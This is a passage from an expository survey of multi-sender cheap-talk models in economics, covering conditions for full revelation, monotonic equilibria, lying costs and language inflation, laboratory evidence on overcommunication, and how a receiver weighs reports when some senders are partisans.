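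When the senders have opposed biases, the receiver must respond to conflicting reports more carefully. Suppose the upward-biased sender reports 0.6 and the downward-biased sender reports 0.5. If the upward-biased sender lied, the quality is 0.5 and he would gain from an action between 0.5 and 0.7. If the downward-biased sender lied, the quality is 0.6 and he would gain from an action between 0.4 and 0.6. To deter both lies, the receiver must choose an action of at most 0.4 or at least 0.7. If the upward-biased sender instead gives the lower report, the receiver can deter both lies with an action equal to either report or anywhere between them.

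Battaglini proves that two senders with opposed biases can reveal everything exactly when the sizes of their biases total no more than half the length of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, a sender biased upward by 0.25 and another biased downward by 0.25 can together reveal everything, although either alone could only babble.

Two partisans who both want a high action can also reveal everything, because the receiver can answer any disagreement with 0. If one wants a high action and the other a low one, they cannot reveal anything. If their reports led her to invest more in a strong project than in a weak one, she would also need a response to a mixed pair, in which the upward partisan sends the report for a strong project and the downward partisan sends the report for a weak one. When the project is weak, the upward partisan could produce this pair by lying, so to deter the lie she must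 invest no more than she would in a weak project. When the project is strong, the downward partisan could produce the same pair by lying, so she must invest no less than she would in a strong project. No investment meets both conditions.

When three or more senders all report honestly, the receiver doesn't need to punish anyone. If all but one agree, she believes the majority, so no sender can change her action by lying alone.

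### What she must believe after a disagreement

To choose 0.4 after hearing 0.5 and 0.6, the receiver must believe that the quality is 0.4 on average, although neither sender reported 0.4. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows this off-path belief because honest senders never disagree. Battaglini constructed equilibria of this kind for opposed biases, but presents them as a theoretical possibility and doesn't claim that they are plausible.

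To test for plausibility, he assumes that each sender has a small, independent chance of unknowingly observing a random quality instead of the true one. Disagreements then happen by accident, and Bayes' rule determines what the receiver believes after each one.

Suppose the true quality and the mistaken observations are both uniform on 0 to 1, and the senders report what they see. After hearing 0.5 and 0.7, the receiver concludes that one of them probably made a mistake, and that each is equally likely to have made it. Her best action is about 0.6. But an upward-biased sender who has seen 0.5 can get exactly what he wants by saying 0.7, so he will not report honestly.

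Battaglini proves that when the state is a single number, no equilibrium in which both senders report truthfully passes this test, whatever their biases. If both biases are large enough, no fully revealing equilibrium of any kind passes it.

The random errors in this test can be very large. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) consider small errors in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*. Their condition, *diagonal continuity*, requires the receiver's action to be close to the right one whenever both senders' observations are close to the truth.

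The rule for two upward-biased senders passes this test. If they see 0.5 and 0.501, the lower report is almost exactly right. Full revelation with opposed biases fails it. Suppose the quality is 0.5, the downward-biased sender sees it correctly and the upward-biased sender sees 0.501. To deter both lies, the receiver must choose at most 0.301 or at least 0.7, so a tiny error by one sender moves her action by about a fifth of the scale.

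Senders biased in the same direction can, however, collude. Two senders who both have an upward bias of 0.1 can agree to add 0.1 to the truth in their reports. The receiver acts on the lower report, so both senders get their ideal action and neither has a reason to break the agreement. Opposed senders cannot do this, because moving the action away from the truth in either direction makes at least one of them worse off.

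### Equilibria with coarser messages

Full revelation may be too fragile to expect, but the receiver could still learn a lot. According to *Monotonic Cheap Talk* (Lu, 2018), Ambrus and Lu (2014) and Rubanov (2015) showed that equilibria arbitrarily close to full revelation can survive Battaglini's kind of error as the range of possible states grows or as more senders join. But when Lu (2017) required equilibria to survive a broader class of errors, generally only a version of Crawford and Sobel's intervals remained.

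Lu's 2018 paper reaches similar equilibria in a simpler way. Like Gordon and colleagues, Lu assumes that messages have an order and that each one covers an unbroken range of states. The receiver must also take a higher action whenever at least one sender's message goes up and none goes down. Lu justifies this requirement by the chance of misunderstanding. A receiver who hears an unexpected combination of messages can't tell whether she has mistaken a high message for a low one or the reverse, so she chooses an action in between.

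In these *monotonic equilibria*, the states divide into a limited number of intervals, and only one sender changes his message at each boundary. In the uniform-quadratic case, the lengths of neighbouring intervals follow the same rule as with one sender, except that *b* is the bias of the sender who changes his message. The interval above the boundary must be longer than the one below if that sender is biased upward, and shorter if he is biased downward.

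With biases of 0.1 in opposite directions, the best equilibrium has three intervals:

- Below 0.2, both senders say "low" and the receiver chooses 0.1.
- Between 0.2 and 0.8, the upward-biased sender says "high", the downward-biased sender says "low", and she chooses 0.5.
- Above 0.8, both say "high" and she chooses 0.9.

Each sender informs the receiver only when he speaks against his bias. The upward-biased sender tells her when the project is very weak, and the downward-biased sender tells her when it is very strong. Lu proves that this pattern holds whenever the senders can be ranked by bias. The receiver can base her decision on how many senders said "high", and under this rule no group of senders can gain by colluding.

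Her expected loss is about 0.019, compared with 0.031 when she hears only one sender. If both senders had an upward bias of 0.1, every interval would again have to be 0.4 longer than the one below it, whichever sender switched. Only two intervals would fit, so the second sender would add nothing. More generally, Lu finds that in the uniform-quadratic case a receiver with many senders to choose from needs only two, the least biased on each side.

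The two theories predict very different outcomes when biases are large. If the senders have opposed biases of 0.25, the receiver can in principle still learn everything by comparing their reports, but learns nothing useful in the monotonic equilibria.

### When the second sender hears the first

Krishna and Morgan studied senders who, unlike those discussed so far, speak in turn, so the second hears the first before choosing his words. *A model of expertise* (2001) shows that full revelation is then impossible. The receiver always gains from consulting both senders if they are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction.

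When two senders speak in turn and each wants an action 0.1 above the true quality, no equilibrium is fully revealing, because the second sender would confirm a small lie by the first. Suppose such an equilibrium existed, so that the receiver's action always matched the quality. If the quality were 0.55, the second sender would want 0.65, but his reply would lead to 0.55. So no reply to the first sender's message can lead to an action between 0.55 and 0.75, because the second sender would prefer any of those to 0.55. Now suppose the quality is 0.5 and the first sender says what he would have said at 0.55. The second sender wants 0.6, and the closest action he can bring about is 0.55, so he replies as if the quality were 0.55. Both senders prefer that action to the 0.5 they would get by being honest.

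A second speaker with a downward bias wants to expose such a lie, but he can't do so at every quality. Suppose the quality is 0.1 and the first speaker claims 0.15. If the quality really were 0.15, the second speaker would want 0.05 but would have to accept 0.15. So no reply can lead to an action from 0 to just below 0.15, because he would prefer any of those to 0.15. When the quality is 0.1, he therefore has to accept 0.15, and the first speaker's lie succeeds.

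This problem arises only near the bottom of the scale. For qualities of at least 0.2, the following rules keep both speakers honest:

1. The first speaker names the quality, or says that it is below 0.2.
2. If he says that it is below 0.2, the receiver chooses 0.1.
3. If he names a quality, the second speaker can confirm it or demand any action at least 0.2 lower, and the receiver does as he says.

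When the first speaker reports the true quality, the second speaker wants an action 0.1 lower. His best available demand is just as far from the action he wants as the true quality is, so he is willing to confirm the report. When the first speaker exaggerates, the second speaker prefers to make a demand, which leaves the first speaker worse off than honesty would. The receiver learns every quality from 0.2 upwards exactly, and her expected loss is only about 0.0007.

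In equilibrium, the second speaker never makes a demand, and the receiver would comply with one only because of what she would believe after hearing it. This equilibrium therefore also depends on off-path beliefs.

The table compares her expected loss in these examples, where every bias has size 0.1.

| What the receiver hears | Both biased upward | Opposed biases |
|---|---|---|
| One sender only | 0.031 | 0.031 |
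| Both at once, punishing disagreement | 0 | 0 |
| Both at once, monotonic equilibrium | 0.031 | 0.019 |
| Both in turn | 0.031 | 0.0007 |

A second sender with the opposite bias always helps, but one with the same bias helps only if he doesn't hear the first sender's message and the two don't collude. Krishna and Morgan also show that opposed senders may reveal everything in a longer debate that allows rebuttals.

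### Asking each sender about a different direction

Battaglini showed that when a decision involves more than one quantity, as many do, two senders can reveal everything without any threat of punishment. Economists have since tested this construction in the laboratory.

Suppose the receiver must set spending on roads and on schools, and the right amounts are independent of each other. One sender wants 10 more for roads than she does but agrees with her about schools. The other wants 10 more for schools but agrees with her about roads. She asks each sender only about the item on which that sender agrees with her. The sender who favours roads can then affect only the school budget, where he wants what she wants, so he tells the truth however large his bias on roads is.

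The method also works when both senders want more for roads. Suppose Rosa wants 10 more for roads, and Sam wants 10 more for roads and 10 more for schools. The receiver asks Rosa for the right total and Sam for the right road budget, and gives schools the remainder.

Sam's answer fixes road spending, so if Rosa overstates the total by 2, the extra 2 goes to schools, where she doesn't want it. If Sam overstates the road budget by 2, schools lose 2, because his answer can't change the total. He ends up 8 short of what he wants on roads and 12 short on schools. If he were honest, he would be 10 short on each. Overstating raises the sum of his squared shortfalls from 200 to 208, so he prefers to be honest.

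Each sender can move the outcome only along a line at right angles to his own bias. The point on that line closest to his own ideal is the receiver's ideal point, so he gains nothing by moving the outcome away from it. The method fails only if the two biases lie along the same line, because the two answers then can't identify a single point. Battaglini extends the result to other smooth, strictly concave payoffs by using the direction in which each sender's payoff is flat at the receiver's ideal point.

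These equilibria avoid the earlier objections. Every pair of answers fits some possible state, so the receiver never has to interpret a contradiction, and the equilibria pass Battaglini's test for errors. With quadratic losses, they also survive collusion. Rosa and Sam would both like a larger road budget, but if either gave the answer needed to get it, the other would want to answer differently.

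Battaglini used the result to address a puzzle about the US Congress. In one-dimensional models, a legislature should want committees whose preferences are close to its own, yet Krehbiel found in 1991 that about a third of the committees he studied had a significant ideological bias. If policy has several dimensions, an extreme committee can still provide useful information.

His opening example fits the theory less well. In the 1977 debate on the Clean Air Act, supporters of tighter rules talked about health and the environment, and opponents talked almost entirely about jobs. But on the simplest reading of the model, a legislature should trust the supporters on jobs and the opponents on health and the environment.

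### When the possible states have limits

Battaglini's construction assumes that each quantity can take any value, including negative ones. Ambrus and Takahashi study cases where the values are restricted. In their example, a policymaker divides a fixed budget among education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more for education and a right-wing analyst wants more for the military, so the policymaker asks the left-wing analyst about the military budget and the right-wing analyst about education.

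Suppose education and the military should each get 40 percent of the budget. If the left-wing analyst says that the military needs 70 percent, that answer and the 40 percent reported for education add up to 110 percent. No possible state fits both answers, so the policymaker must again decide how to respond to the contradiction.

Whether the receiver can deter such lies depends on the size and direction of the biases and on the shape of the set of possible states. If the set is a disc, two senders whose biases point in different directions can reveal everything only if neither bias is larger than the disc's radius. If the set is a square, two senders who both want more of both quantities can reveal everything however biased they are. When their reports contradict each other, the receiver can choose the corner where both quantities are lowest, which neither sender would lie to reach.

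Ambrus and Takahashi prove that full revelation is possible for arbitrarily large biases only if some possible state is the worst for both senders in this sense. If the set of states has a smooth edge, no state is worst for two different directions of bias, so the senders must be biased in exactly the same direction. They conclude that the boundary of the set matters more than the number of dimensions. The same rule applies to a single scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is the worst state for every upward-biased sender but not for a downward-biased one.

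Diagonal continuity is harder still to satisfy. If the set is two-dimensional with a smooth edge and the biases point in different directions, no fully revealing equilibrium satisfies it, however small the biases. Near the edge, tiny disagreements again require large punishments. But with two or more dimensions and mild conditions on how likely each state is, an informative equilibrium does satisfy it, however large the biases, provided they don't point in exactly opposite directions.

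Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019) reach a more favourable result for a receiver who is unsure of both the size and the direction of each bias. They assume that each sender's possible biases form a cone, a set of directions that includes biases of every size. Whenever full revelation is possible in this setting, the receiver can achieve it with small punishments for small deviations. But full revelation is harder to achieve, because the same responses must deter senders with many different biases.

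### Does competition help the receiver?

People often defend competition between newspapers, or between lawyers in court, by arguing that rivals expose each other's distortions. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) compares one biased source with two opposed ones. The receiver can only act or not act.

In cheap talk, a second sender does not necessarily help the receiver. Babbling is still an equilibrium, and the receiver can listen to one sender and ignore the other, who then has no reason to say anything informative. Any outcome possible with one sender is therefore still possible with two.

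A second sender can help if both senders say which option they prefer and the receiver uses both recommendations. Suppose the state is uniform on −1 to 1 and equals the receiver's payoff from acting, while doing nothing pays 0. One sender wants her to act whenever the state is above −0.5, and the other only when it is above 0.25. If she hears only the more eager sender, she follows his advice and gets 0.188 on average. If she hears both, they disagree when the state is between −0.5 and 0.25. Her average payoff from acting in that range would be negative, so she does nothing when they disagree, and her overall average payoff rises to 0.234. Full information would give her 0.25.

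A more biased opponent is less useful. If the cautious sender recommended acting only when the state was above 0.75, the average state when the two senders disagreed would be positive. The receiver would then act despite his objection and get an expected payoff of 0.188, the same as without him. In this kind of equilibrium she always follows one of the two senders, so competition helps her by letting her follow the better one.

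Competition between senders can improve the receiver's decisions and still reduce the combined payoff of everyone involved. Sanesi and Vaccari show that this happens when the opposing sender stops the receiver from taking an action that would have benefited the senders more than it harmed her.

The case for competition is stronger when the cost of lying rises with the size of the lie. A source whom the receiver ignores then tells the truth, because lying would bring him a cost and no benefit, and this gives her a reason to listen. Sanesi and Vaccari compare markets with one and two sources, using the same rule to select equilibria in both. They find that adding a second source with opposed interests benefits the receiver if that source's cost of lying is high enough. The selection rule matters because a sufficiently sceptical receiver could learn almost everything from a single source.

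When lying is costly, it also matters whether the receiver hears the senders at the same time or in turn. In Vaccari (2023), *Competition in costly talk*, two opposed senders report at the same time, and the equilibria in which she always chooses correctly fail tests like Battaglini's. In the equilibria that pass, the senders sometimes exaggerate and she sometimes chooses wrongly. Vaccari (2022), *Efficient Communication in Organizations*, finds that she can do better by hearing opposed senders publicly and in turn. The first report determines how strong a claim the second sender must make to overturn it. In equilibrium both senders tell the truth, she always chooses correctly, and they cannot gain by colluding. This result depends on the cost of lying. With cheap talk and two options, she learns nothing in any state where every sender wants the opposite of what she would want if she knew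 the state.

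## Do people in experiments behave as the theory predicts?

Economists test these models by having people, usually students, play the games. Crawford's *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (1998) describes the usual design. The experimenters announce the rules and payoffs to everyone, match players randomly and anonymously for each round, and pay them according to their results. Random matching keeps senders from building a reputation with one receiver, which would change the game.

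### Less information as the bias grows

Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji (1995), in *An experimental study of strategic information transmission*, ran the first direct test of Crawford and Sobel's predictions. In each session, four senders and four receivers played 12 rounds in changing pairs. There were four states and four actions, and a sender could name one state or several neighbouring ones. As the players' preferences moved apart, messages became less informative and receivers' actions matched the state less often. The effect on matching was weak between adjacent levels of bias and much stronger between levels further apart.

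With only four states, the equilibria are hard to tell apart. A receiver who learns nothing is indifferent between actions 2 and 3. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, point out that if she breaks the tie by following the message, babbling looks like full honesty half the time. Their own experiment, published in 2006, avoids this problem. The state is 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 with equal probability, and the receiver can choose any whole number from 1 to 9. She earns most when her action equals the state, while the sender wants her action to exceed the state by a known bias. In the main sessions, 92 students, mostly undergraduates at UCLA, played 20 to 31 rounds, and no two met more than once.

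In the best equilibrium, the sender reveals less as his bias grows. With a bias of 0.5, he can be completely honest. With 1.2, he can separate 1 and 3 from the higher states, and with 2 he can separate only 1 from the rest. With a bias of 4, he can say nothing credible, because even in state 1 he wants 5, the action that an uninformed receiver would choose.

The table compares the predicted correlations with the actual ones. A correlation of 1 means that two numbers rise together in a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

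| Bias | State and message: predicted, actual | Message and action: predicted, actual | State and action: predicted, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00, 0.39 | 0.00, 0.54 | 0.00, 0.21 |

All three correlations fall as the bias grows, as the theory predicts. But at every bias above 0.5, senders revealed more and receivers followed the messages more closely than in the best equilibrium. Economists call this *overcommunication*. It did not always improve decisions, since at biases of 1.2 and 2 the receivers' actions tracked the state slightly less well than in that equilibrium.

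### Too much honesty and too much trust

The departure from theory is clearest at a bias of 4, where Cai and Wang collected 580 observations.

| Message | Number of messages | Average true state | Receivers' average action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 53 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 80 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 84 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 332 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

Low messages usually meant low states. If senders had babbled, the average state would have been about 5 after every message. Receivers were therefore right to pay attention to the messages, but they didn't discount them enough. After every message except "1", they chose too high an action on average.

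This mistake lost receivers more points than the information could have gained them. They could have earned about 77 points a round if they had known what each message meant on average, and about 72 by always choosing 5, whatever the message. They actually earned 66, while senders earned 37, compared with the 29 that the theory predicts for senders.

In equilibrium, a sender cannot raise the receiver's average action. In this experiment, the average action was 5.6, above the average state of 4.9. *A Laboratory Test of the No-Policy-Bias Implication of the Crawford-Sobel Game* reports that receivers' average choices were biased in every version of an experiment, and attributes the bias to people's tendency to underestimate how strategic others are.

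Receivers show the same kind of trust in other games. *Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey of Experiments and Theoretical Foundations* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017) describes a market experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz in which only the seller knew an asset's quality. Theory predicted no trade, with or without cheap talk. When sellers could make claims, more trades took place, mainly because gullible buyers paid too much. *Do Liars Believe?* (Sheremeta and Shields, 2012) reports an investment game in which 60 percent of senders adopted the strategy of sending a favourable message when the state was unfavourable, yet 67 percent of receivers invested after a favourable message.

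Inexperience doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In Cai and Wang's longest session, 32 students played 31 rounds at a bias of 4, and their behaviour did not clearly move towards equilibrium. Deference to experts doesn't explain it either. When Cai and Wang gave senders a signal that was sometimes random, receivers relied on the messages about as much.

### How far ahead do players think?

One explanation is that people reason only a few steps ahead. In a *level-k* model of cheap talk, a level-0 sender tells the truth and a level-0 receiver believes him. A level-1 sender expects the receiver to believe him, so he names the action he wants. A level-1 receiver expects this and corrects for it. A level-2 sender expects her correction and exaggerates further.

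With a bias of 4, a level-1 sender says "5" when the state is 1 and "7" when it is 3. In Cai and Wang's data, the state was most often 1 when senders said "5" and 3 when they said "7". A level-2 sender says "9" in every state, and more than half of all messages were "9". Babbling would also allow senders to say "9" every time, but it doesn't explain why they would choose "9" over any other message.

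Cai and Wang could assign about three quarters of the students to a type. Few were completely truthful or credulous. Most of the senders they classified were at level 1 or 2. Players at different levels often played each other, and their gains and losses partly cancelled out. This may explain why average payoffs stayed fairly close to the equilibrium predictions.

Choices alone do not prove that people reason this way. Cai and Wang also fit the data fairly well with a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which players hold correct beliefs but make mistakes, and make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff.

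Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, looked for evidence of senders' reasoning. The states, messages and actions in their game ran from 1 to 5, and the sender wanted an action 0, 1 or 2 above the state. An eye tracker recorded which payoffs the sender looked at and how wide his pupils were.

Wang and colleagues report in an earlier draft that senders looked at the receivers' payoffs much less than at their own. Senders also concentrated on the payoffs for the true state. To work out an equilibrium, a sender would need to consider the other states too, because the receiver's reply depends on all the states that could have led to the message. The eye movements are consistent with a sender who starts from the truth and reasons a step or two from there.

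Senders' pupils also widened more around the time they told a bigger lie. Guilt or the mental effort of deceiving someone could cause this, so pupil widening alone can't show whether people dislike lying. Senders' eye movements and messages together predicted the true state about twice as often as equilibrium would allow. Wang and colleagues estimate that receivers could have earned 16 to 21 percent more if they had known where senders were looking.

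### Dislike of lying, or an expectation of trust?

A sender may be honest because he dislikes lying, or because he expects receivers to take his words literally and honesty is then in his interest. That expectation could come from shallow reasoning or from a correct judgement of how trusting receivers are.

*Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) reports an experiment designed to separate these motives, with 240 undergraduates in Hong Kong. In the main game, the sender sees a colour, which is equally likely to be Blue or Green. He then says "Blue", "Green" or "either", and the receiver chooses X, Y or Z. The table gives both players' payoffs.

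| Receiver's choice | Sender's payoff if Blue | Sender's payoff if Green | Receiver's payoff if Blue | Receiver's payoff if Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 30 | 80 | 10 |
| Y | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Z | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Full honesty isn't an equilibrium, because if the receiver believed the sender, a sender who saw Green would get 10 by admitting it and 30 by saying "Blue". In the only equilibrium outcome, the receiver learns nothing, chooses Z and earns 50. In the experiment, receivers earned 57.6 on average.

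Even a selfish sender can have a reason not to lie in this game. If he sees Green and expects the receiver to take messages literally, saying "either" should lead her to choose Z, which pays him 50, whereas "Blue" would get him only 30. Senders who saw Green said "either" 53 percent of the time, "Blue" 43 percent and "Green" 4 percent.

To find out why, Lafky and colleagues put 160 of the students in teams of two. Before choosing, teammates told each other what they expected the other side to do, what they recommended and why. The computer then used one teammate's choice for the whole team, so each had a reason to explain their thinking well.

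Senders chose the most profitable message available, given their stated expectations, 85 percent of the time. Their written explanations mentioned payoffs in 95 percent of cases and a wish to be truthful for its own sake in only 6 percent. Senders expected the receiver to choose Z regardless of the message, as she would in equilibrium, only 7 percent of the time.

Two further checks suggest that honesty and kindness explain little of the senders' truth-telling. In the first, each student saw two dice rolls and was asked to report the lower number, but earned more for a higher report. No other player was involved, so only a dislike of lying or a concern for appearances could keep them honest. Only 28 percent reported truthfully. As a group, the truthful students also made fewer false statements in the colour game, but comparisons between individuals almost never found a significant link. In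 the second, senders knew whether a round would count towards the receiver's pay. They told the truth in 81 percent of the rounds that counted and 79 percent of those that didn't.

These results suggest that senders' expectations explain their messages better than a dislike of lying does, but they don't show where the expectations came from. Lafky and colleagues attribute them to differences in strategic thinking. The senders' expectations were fairly accurate, however. In about 65 percent of cases, they expected receivers to answer "Blue" with X and "either" with Z. Receivers answered "Blue" with X 62 percent of the time and "either" with Z 49 percent of the time. A sender who had reasoned the game through and knew how receivers tended to respond could have sent the same messages.

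Receivers' choices are clearer evidence of limited reasoning. When a sender said "either", the colour was Green 92 percent of the time. Receivers would have earned about 74 on average by choosing Y and 50 by choosing Z, yet about half chose Z. They had no feedback between rounds from which to learn this.

Dislike of lying may still play some part. Blume and colleagues report that Wood fitted a model with both limited reasoning and honesty to data from a similar game. He found that both contributed, but limited reasoning mattered more.

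### Inflated claims

If senders dislike lying, even slightly, the theory changes. Suppose the state can be any number and the sender wants the action to exceed the state by *b*. His loss is the squared distance between the action and his ideal, plus *k* times the squared distance between his claim and the state.

In one equilibrium, every sender overstates the state by the same amount, *c*, and the receiver subtracts *c* from whatever she hears. The action is then *b* lower than the sender wants. If he raises his claim a little, he gains in proportion to *b* and pays in proportion to *kc*. He has no reason to change it when these are equal, which gives

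*c* = *b*/*k*.

With *b* = 0.1 and *k* = 0.25, the sender adds 0.4 to the truth, and the receiver subtracts 0.4 and learns the state exactly. This is *language inflation*. The sender deceives nobody, but he has to keep exaggerating because the receiver would subtract 0.4 from an honest claim too.

When claims have an upper limit, senders with high states have little room to exaggerate. Bertomeu (2026), in *Private Languages*, credits Kartik (2009) with equilibria in which the receiver can tell low states apart, while senders with high states all make the highest possible claim. Suppose the state and the claims both run from 0 to 1, with *b* = 0.1 and *k* = 1. In one such equilibrium, the receiver learns every state below about 0.86 exactly. Senders with higher states all claim 1, and she responds with 0.93. Her expected loss is about 0.0002, compared with 0.031 in the best equilibrium when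 lying is free.

Credulous receivers can have a similar effect even when lying doesn't itself reduce the sender's payoff. Blume and colleagues report that Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani showed in 2007 that messages can reveal every state if some receivers are credulous and the states have no upper limit. Suppose again that the state can be any number, and that a share *q* of receivers believe every claim. Senders then inflate their claims by *b*/*q*. If *b* = 0.1 and a quarter of receivers are credulous, the inflation is again 0.4. Sophisticated receivers subtract it, but credulous ones choose an action 0.4 too high. That is 0.3 higher than the sender wants, which deters him from exaggerating further.

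Models with lying costs and models with credulous receivers both predict messages that are inflated but still informative, as in Cai and Wang's experiment. Only credulity also explains why the receivers' actions were too high on average, because sophisticated receivers' errors average to zero even when lying is costly.

In Chen and colleagues' model, the effect of penalties for lying fades as the penalties shrink, leading back to interval equilibria. Bertomeu finds that messages can instead become almost fully revealing as the penalties shrink. In his model, the sender is penalized for departing from a private standard that the receiver can't see, such as an analyst's own valuation model.

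As a simple case, suppose the state is normally distributed and the private standard equals the state plus independent noise of the same variance. The sender's bias is 0.1, and *k* now measures the loss from departing from the standard. The results below are for an equilibrium in which the receiver's action rises linearly with the report.

| Cost, *k* | Average inflation | Share of the receiver's uncertainty that remains |
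|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 0.01% |

As the cost falls, the sender relies less on his private standard, so less of its noise enters his report. His report depends more on his wish to influence the action, which varies with the true state. When the cost is exactly zero, the game is cheap talk again, and his report can reveal only which interval the state lies in.

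The receiver's gain in precision hurts the sender. When the range of possible states is unbounded, the total cost of the sender's inflated reports grows without limit as *k* approaches zero. Bertomeu notes that the sender may be worse off than under babbling.

### Two senders in the laboratory

Lai, Lim and Wang (2015) tested Battaglini's method of relying on each of two biased senders only on the dimension where he agrees with the receiver. The state had a horizontal and a vertical dimension, each with two possible values. Two senders each recommended one of four actions to a receiver. Neither sender ever had the same favourite action as the receiver, but each agreed with her on one dimension. The players played 50 rounds in random groups.

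Blume and colleagues report that receivers generally identified the state more often with two senders than with one, as the theory predicts. But players' behavior also depended on details that should not matter in theory. Players followed the fully revealing equilibrium much more closely when each sender had only two messages, which matched the dimension on which that sender agreed with the receiver. They followed it less closely when Lai, Lim and Wang removed one of the four states, so that the two senders' messages could contradict each other.

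Vespa and Wilson found a similar limit in an experiment with many more states. Players came reasonably close to the theory when each sender agreed with the receiver about one of the two quantities as presented. When the receiver had to combine the quantities to find the direction of agreement, senders exaggerated in their own favour and full revelation disappeared.

Competition worked less well on a single scale with hidden biases. Minozzi and Woon had two senders report a number that lay between −100 and 100, but let them make claims from −150 to 150. Receivers did well by averaging the two claims. But the senders exaggerated more as the rounds went on, and communication broke down.

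### Students and small stakes

A mistake in these experiments costs very little. At a bias of 4, Cai and Wang's receivers earned about 6 points a round less than the theory predicts, or about 12 cents at the exchange rate in the longest session. Students in that session earned between $12.70 and $45.10 from the game, and the teams in Hong Kong averaged about $16 each, including a fee for turning up.

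With larger stakes, receivers might think harder and trust less, but senders might lie less if their lies did more harm. Lafky and colleagues accept that concern for others could matter more with higher payoffs, and cite Gneezy's 2005 finding that people consider how much a lie would hurt someone else.

It is also unclear how well students represent professional advisers and their clients. Stock analysts may have years of practice at exaggerating, and investors at discounting what analysts say. The students didn't learn over 31 rounds in one sitting, but professionals might learn over a career.

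Not all experimental subjects overcommunicate. In *Can there be a market for cheap-talk information?*, subjects gave poor information even when doing so earned them nothing extra, and markets for that information collapsed. Subjects who deceived others tended to be envious or otherwise antisocial.

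## How should a receiver combine many reports when some come from partisans?

A drug regulator, a pollster or a review site may hear from dozens or thousands of senders without knowing which are partisans. In a small panel whose members all know the truth, the receiver can catch a liar by comparing reports. That works less well in a crowd, where honest senders make mistakes and so also disagree with each other. The receiver then has to judge how strong each report is as evidence.

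### What one report is worth

Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be high or low. Sixty percent of the senders are aligned with the receiver. Each honestly reports his own impression, which is right 80 percent of the time. The other 40 percent are partisans who always report "high". The receiver knows these percentages but can't tell the two groups apart.

If quality is high, a randomly chosen sender says "high" with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.88. If it is low, he says "high" with probability 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.52. A "high" report is therefore only 1.69 times as probable when quality is high as when it is low. This number, the report's *likelihood ratio*, would be 4 without partisans. A "low" report can come only from an aligned sender, so its ratio is still 4, in favour of low quality.

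The receiver starts with even odds that quality is high, then multiplies them by 1.69 for each "high" report and divides them by 4 for each "low" report. If three senders say "high" and two say "low", the odds become 1.69³ divided by 4², or about 0.3 to 1. There is then a 77 percent chance that quality is low, even though most reports were "high".

In a large group, a raw majority is useless because about 52 percent of senders say "high" even when quality is low, so "high" wins in both states. With these signals, this happens whenever partisans make up more than 37.5 percent of senders.

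The receiver can find the correct cut-off by adding the logarithms of the reports' likelihood ratios. Each "high" report adds 0.526 to the case for high quality, and each "low" report subtracts 1.386. The total is zero when 72.5 percent of reports are "high", so she should conclude that quality is high only above that share. In a large group, the share will be near 52 percent if quality is low and 88 percent if it is high, so she will rarely be in doubt. If the states were not equally likely, or if one kind of mistake were worse for her, she would start the sum from a different number, which matters less as more reports come in.

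Aligned senders have no reason to misreport under this rule. A sender's report changes the decision only when the other reports are nearly balanced, and in that case he wants the decision to follow his own impression.

But the receiver has to know which way the partisans lean. A 52 percent share of "high" reports would also arise if quality were high and 35 percent of senders always said "low". She could not distinguish the two cases from the reports alone.

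### Partisans on both sides

Now suppose that half of the partisans always say "high" and half always say "low". Each report is correct with probability 0.68, which gives a ratio of 0.68/0.32 = 2.125 in either direction, so a simple majority is again the right rule. If the receiver could identify the partisans, she would ignore their reports and give every other report its full ratio of 4.

The table gives the probability that she judges the quality correctly.

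| Partisans (40 percent of senders) | 1 report | 5 reports | 25 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say "high", raw majority | 68% | 72% | 71% |
| All say "high", correct cut-off | 68% | 84% | 98% |
| Evenly split, majority | 68% | 81% | 97% |
| Identified and ignored | 68% | 87% | 99% |

Opposed partisans cancel out on average, which is why the majority rule works, but they make both kinds of report less reliable. Partisans who all lean one way make only the reports favoring their side less reliable, so in this example a receiver who knows which way they lean and uses the right cut-off is better off with them than with opposed partisans.

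### When senders can claim to be certain

So far each sender has had only two possible messages. Real experts also differ in how sure they are, and a receiver would like to give more weight to those who know more. In *Fake Experts*, Lahr and Winkelmann (2019) ask what happens to that extra weight when partisans can also claim to be certain. Their main example is a regulator taking advice on a new drug. They cite a 2018 investigation in *Science* that found that most of 107 scientists who had advised the US Food and Drug Administration on 28 drugs received payments from the makers or their competitors.

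If all senders are aligned, each can report how probable he thinks each state is. The receiver converts every report into a weight, the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, and adds the weights. A sender who is nearly certain can outweigh many who lean only slightly the other way.

Partisans distort the combined reports by copying whichever message carries the most weight in their direction. In the equilibrium that is best for the receiver, aligned senders still state their true beliefs, but she caps the weight of any one message. She takes every message below the cap at face value, as she could with a single adviser who might be a partisan.

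To see how the cap works, suppose half of the aligned senders in the running example are right 95 percent of the time and the other half 65 percent. Each knows which half he is in, and their average accuracy is still 80 percent. All partisans want the receiver to believe that quality is high. The ratios for the two possible "high" messages are as follows.

| Share of partisans | "Certainly high" | "Probably high" |
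|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 1.86 |
| 1% | 13.8 | 1.86 |
| 10% | 4.3 | 1.86 |
| 20% | 2.6 | 1.86 |
| 40% | 1.69 | 1.69 |

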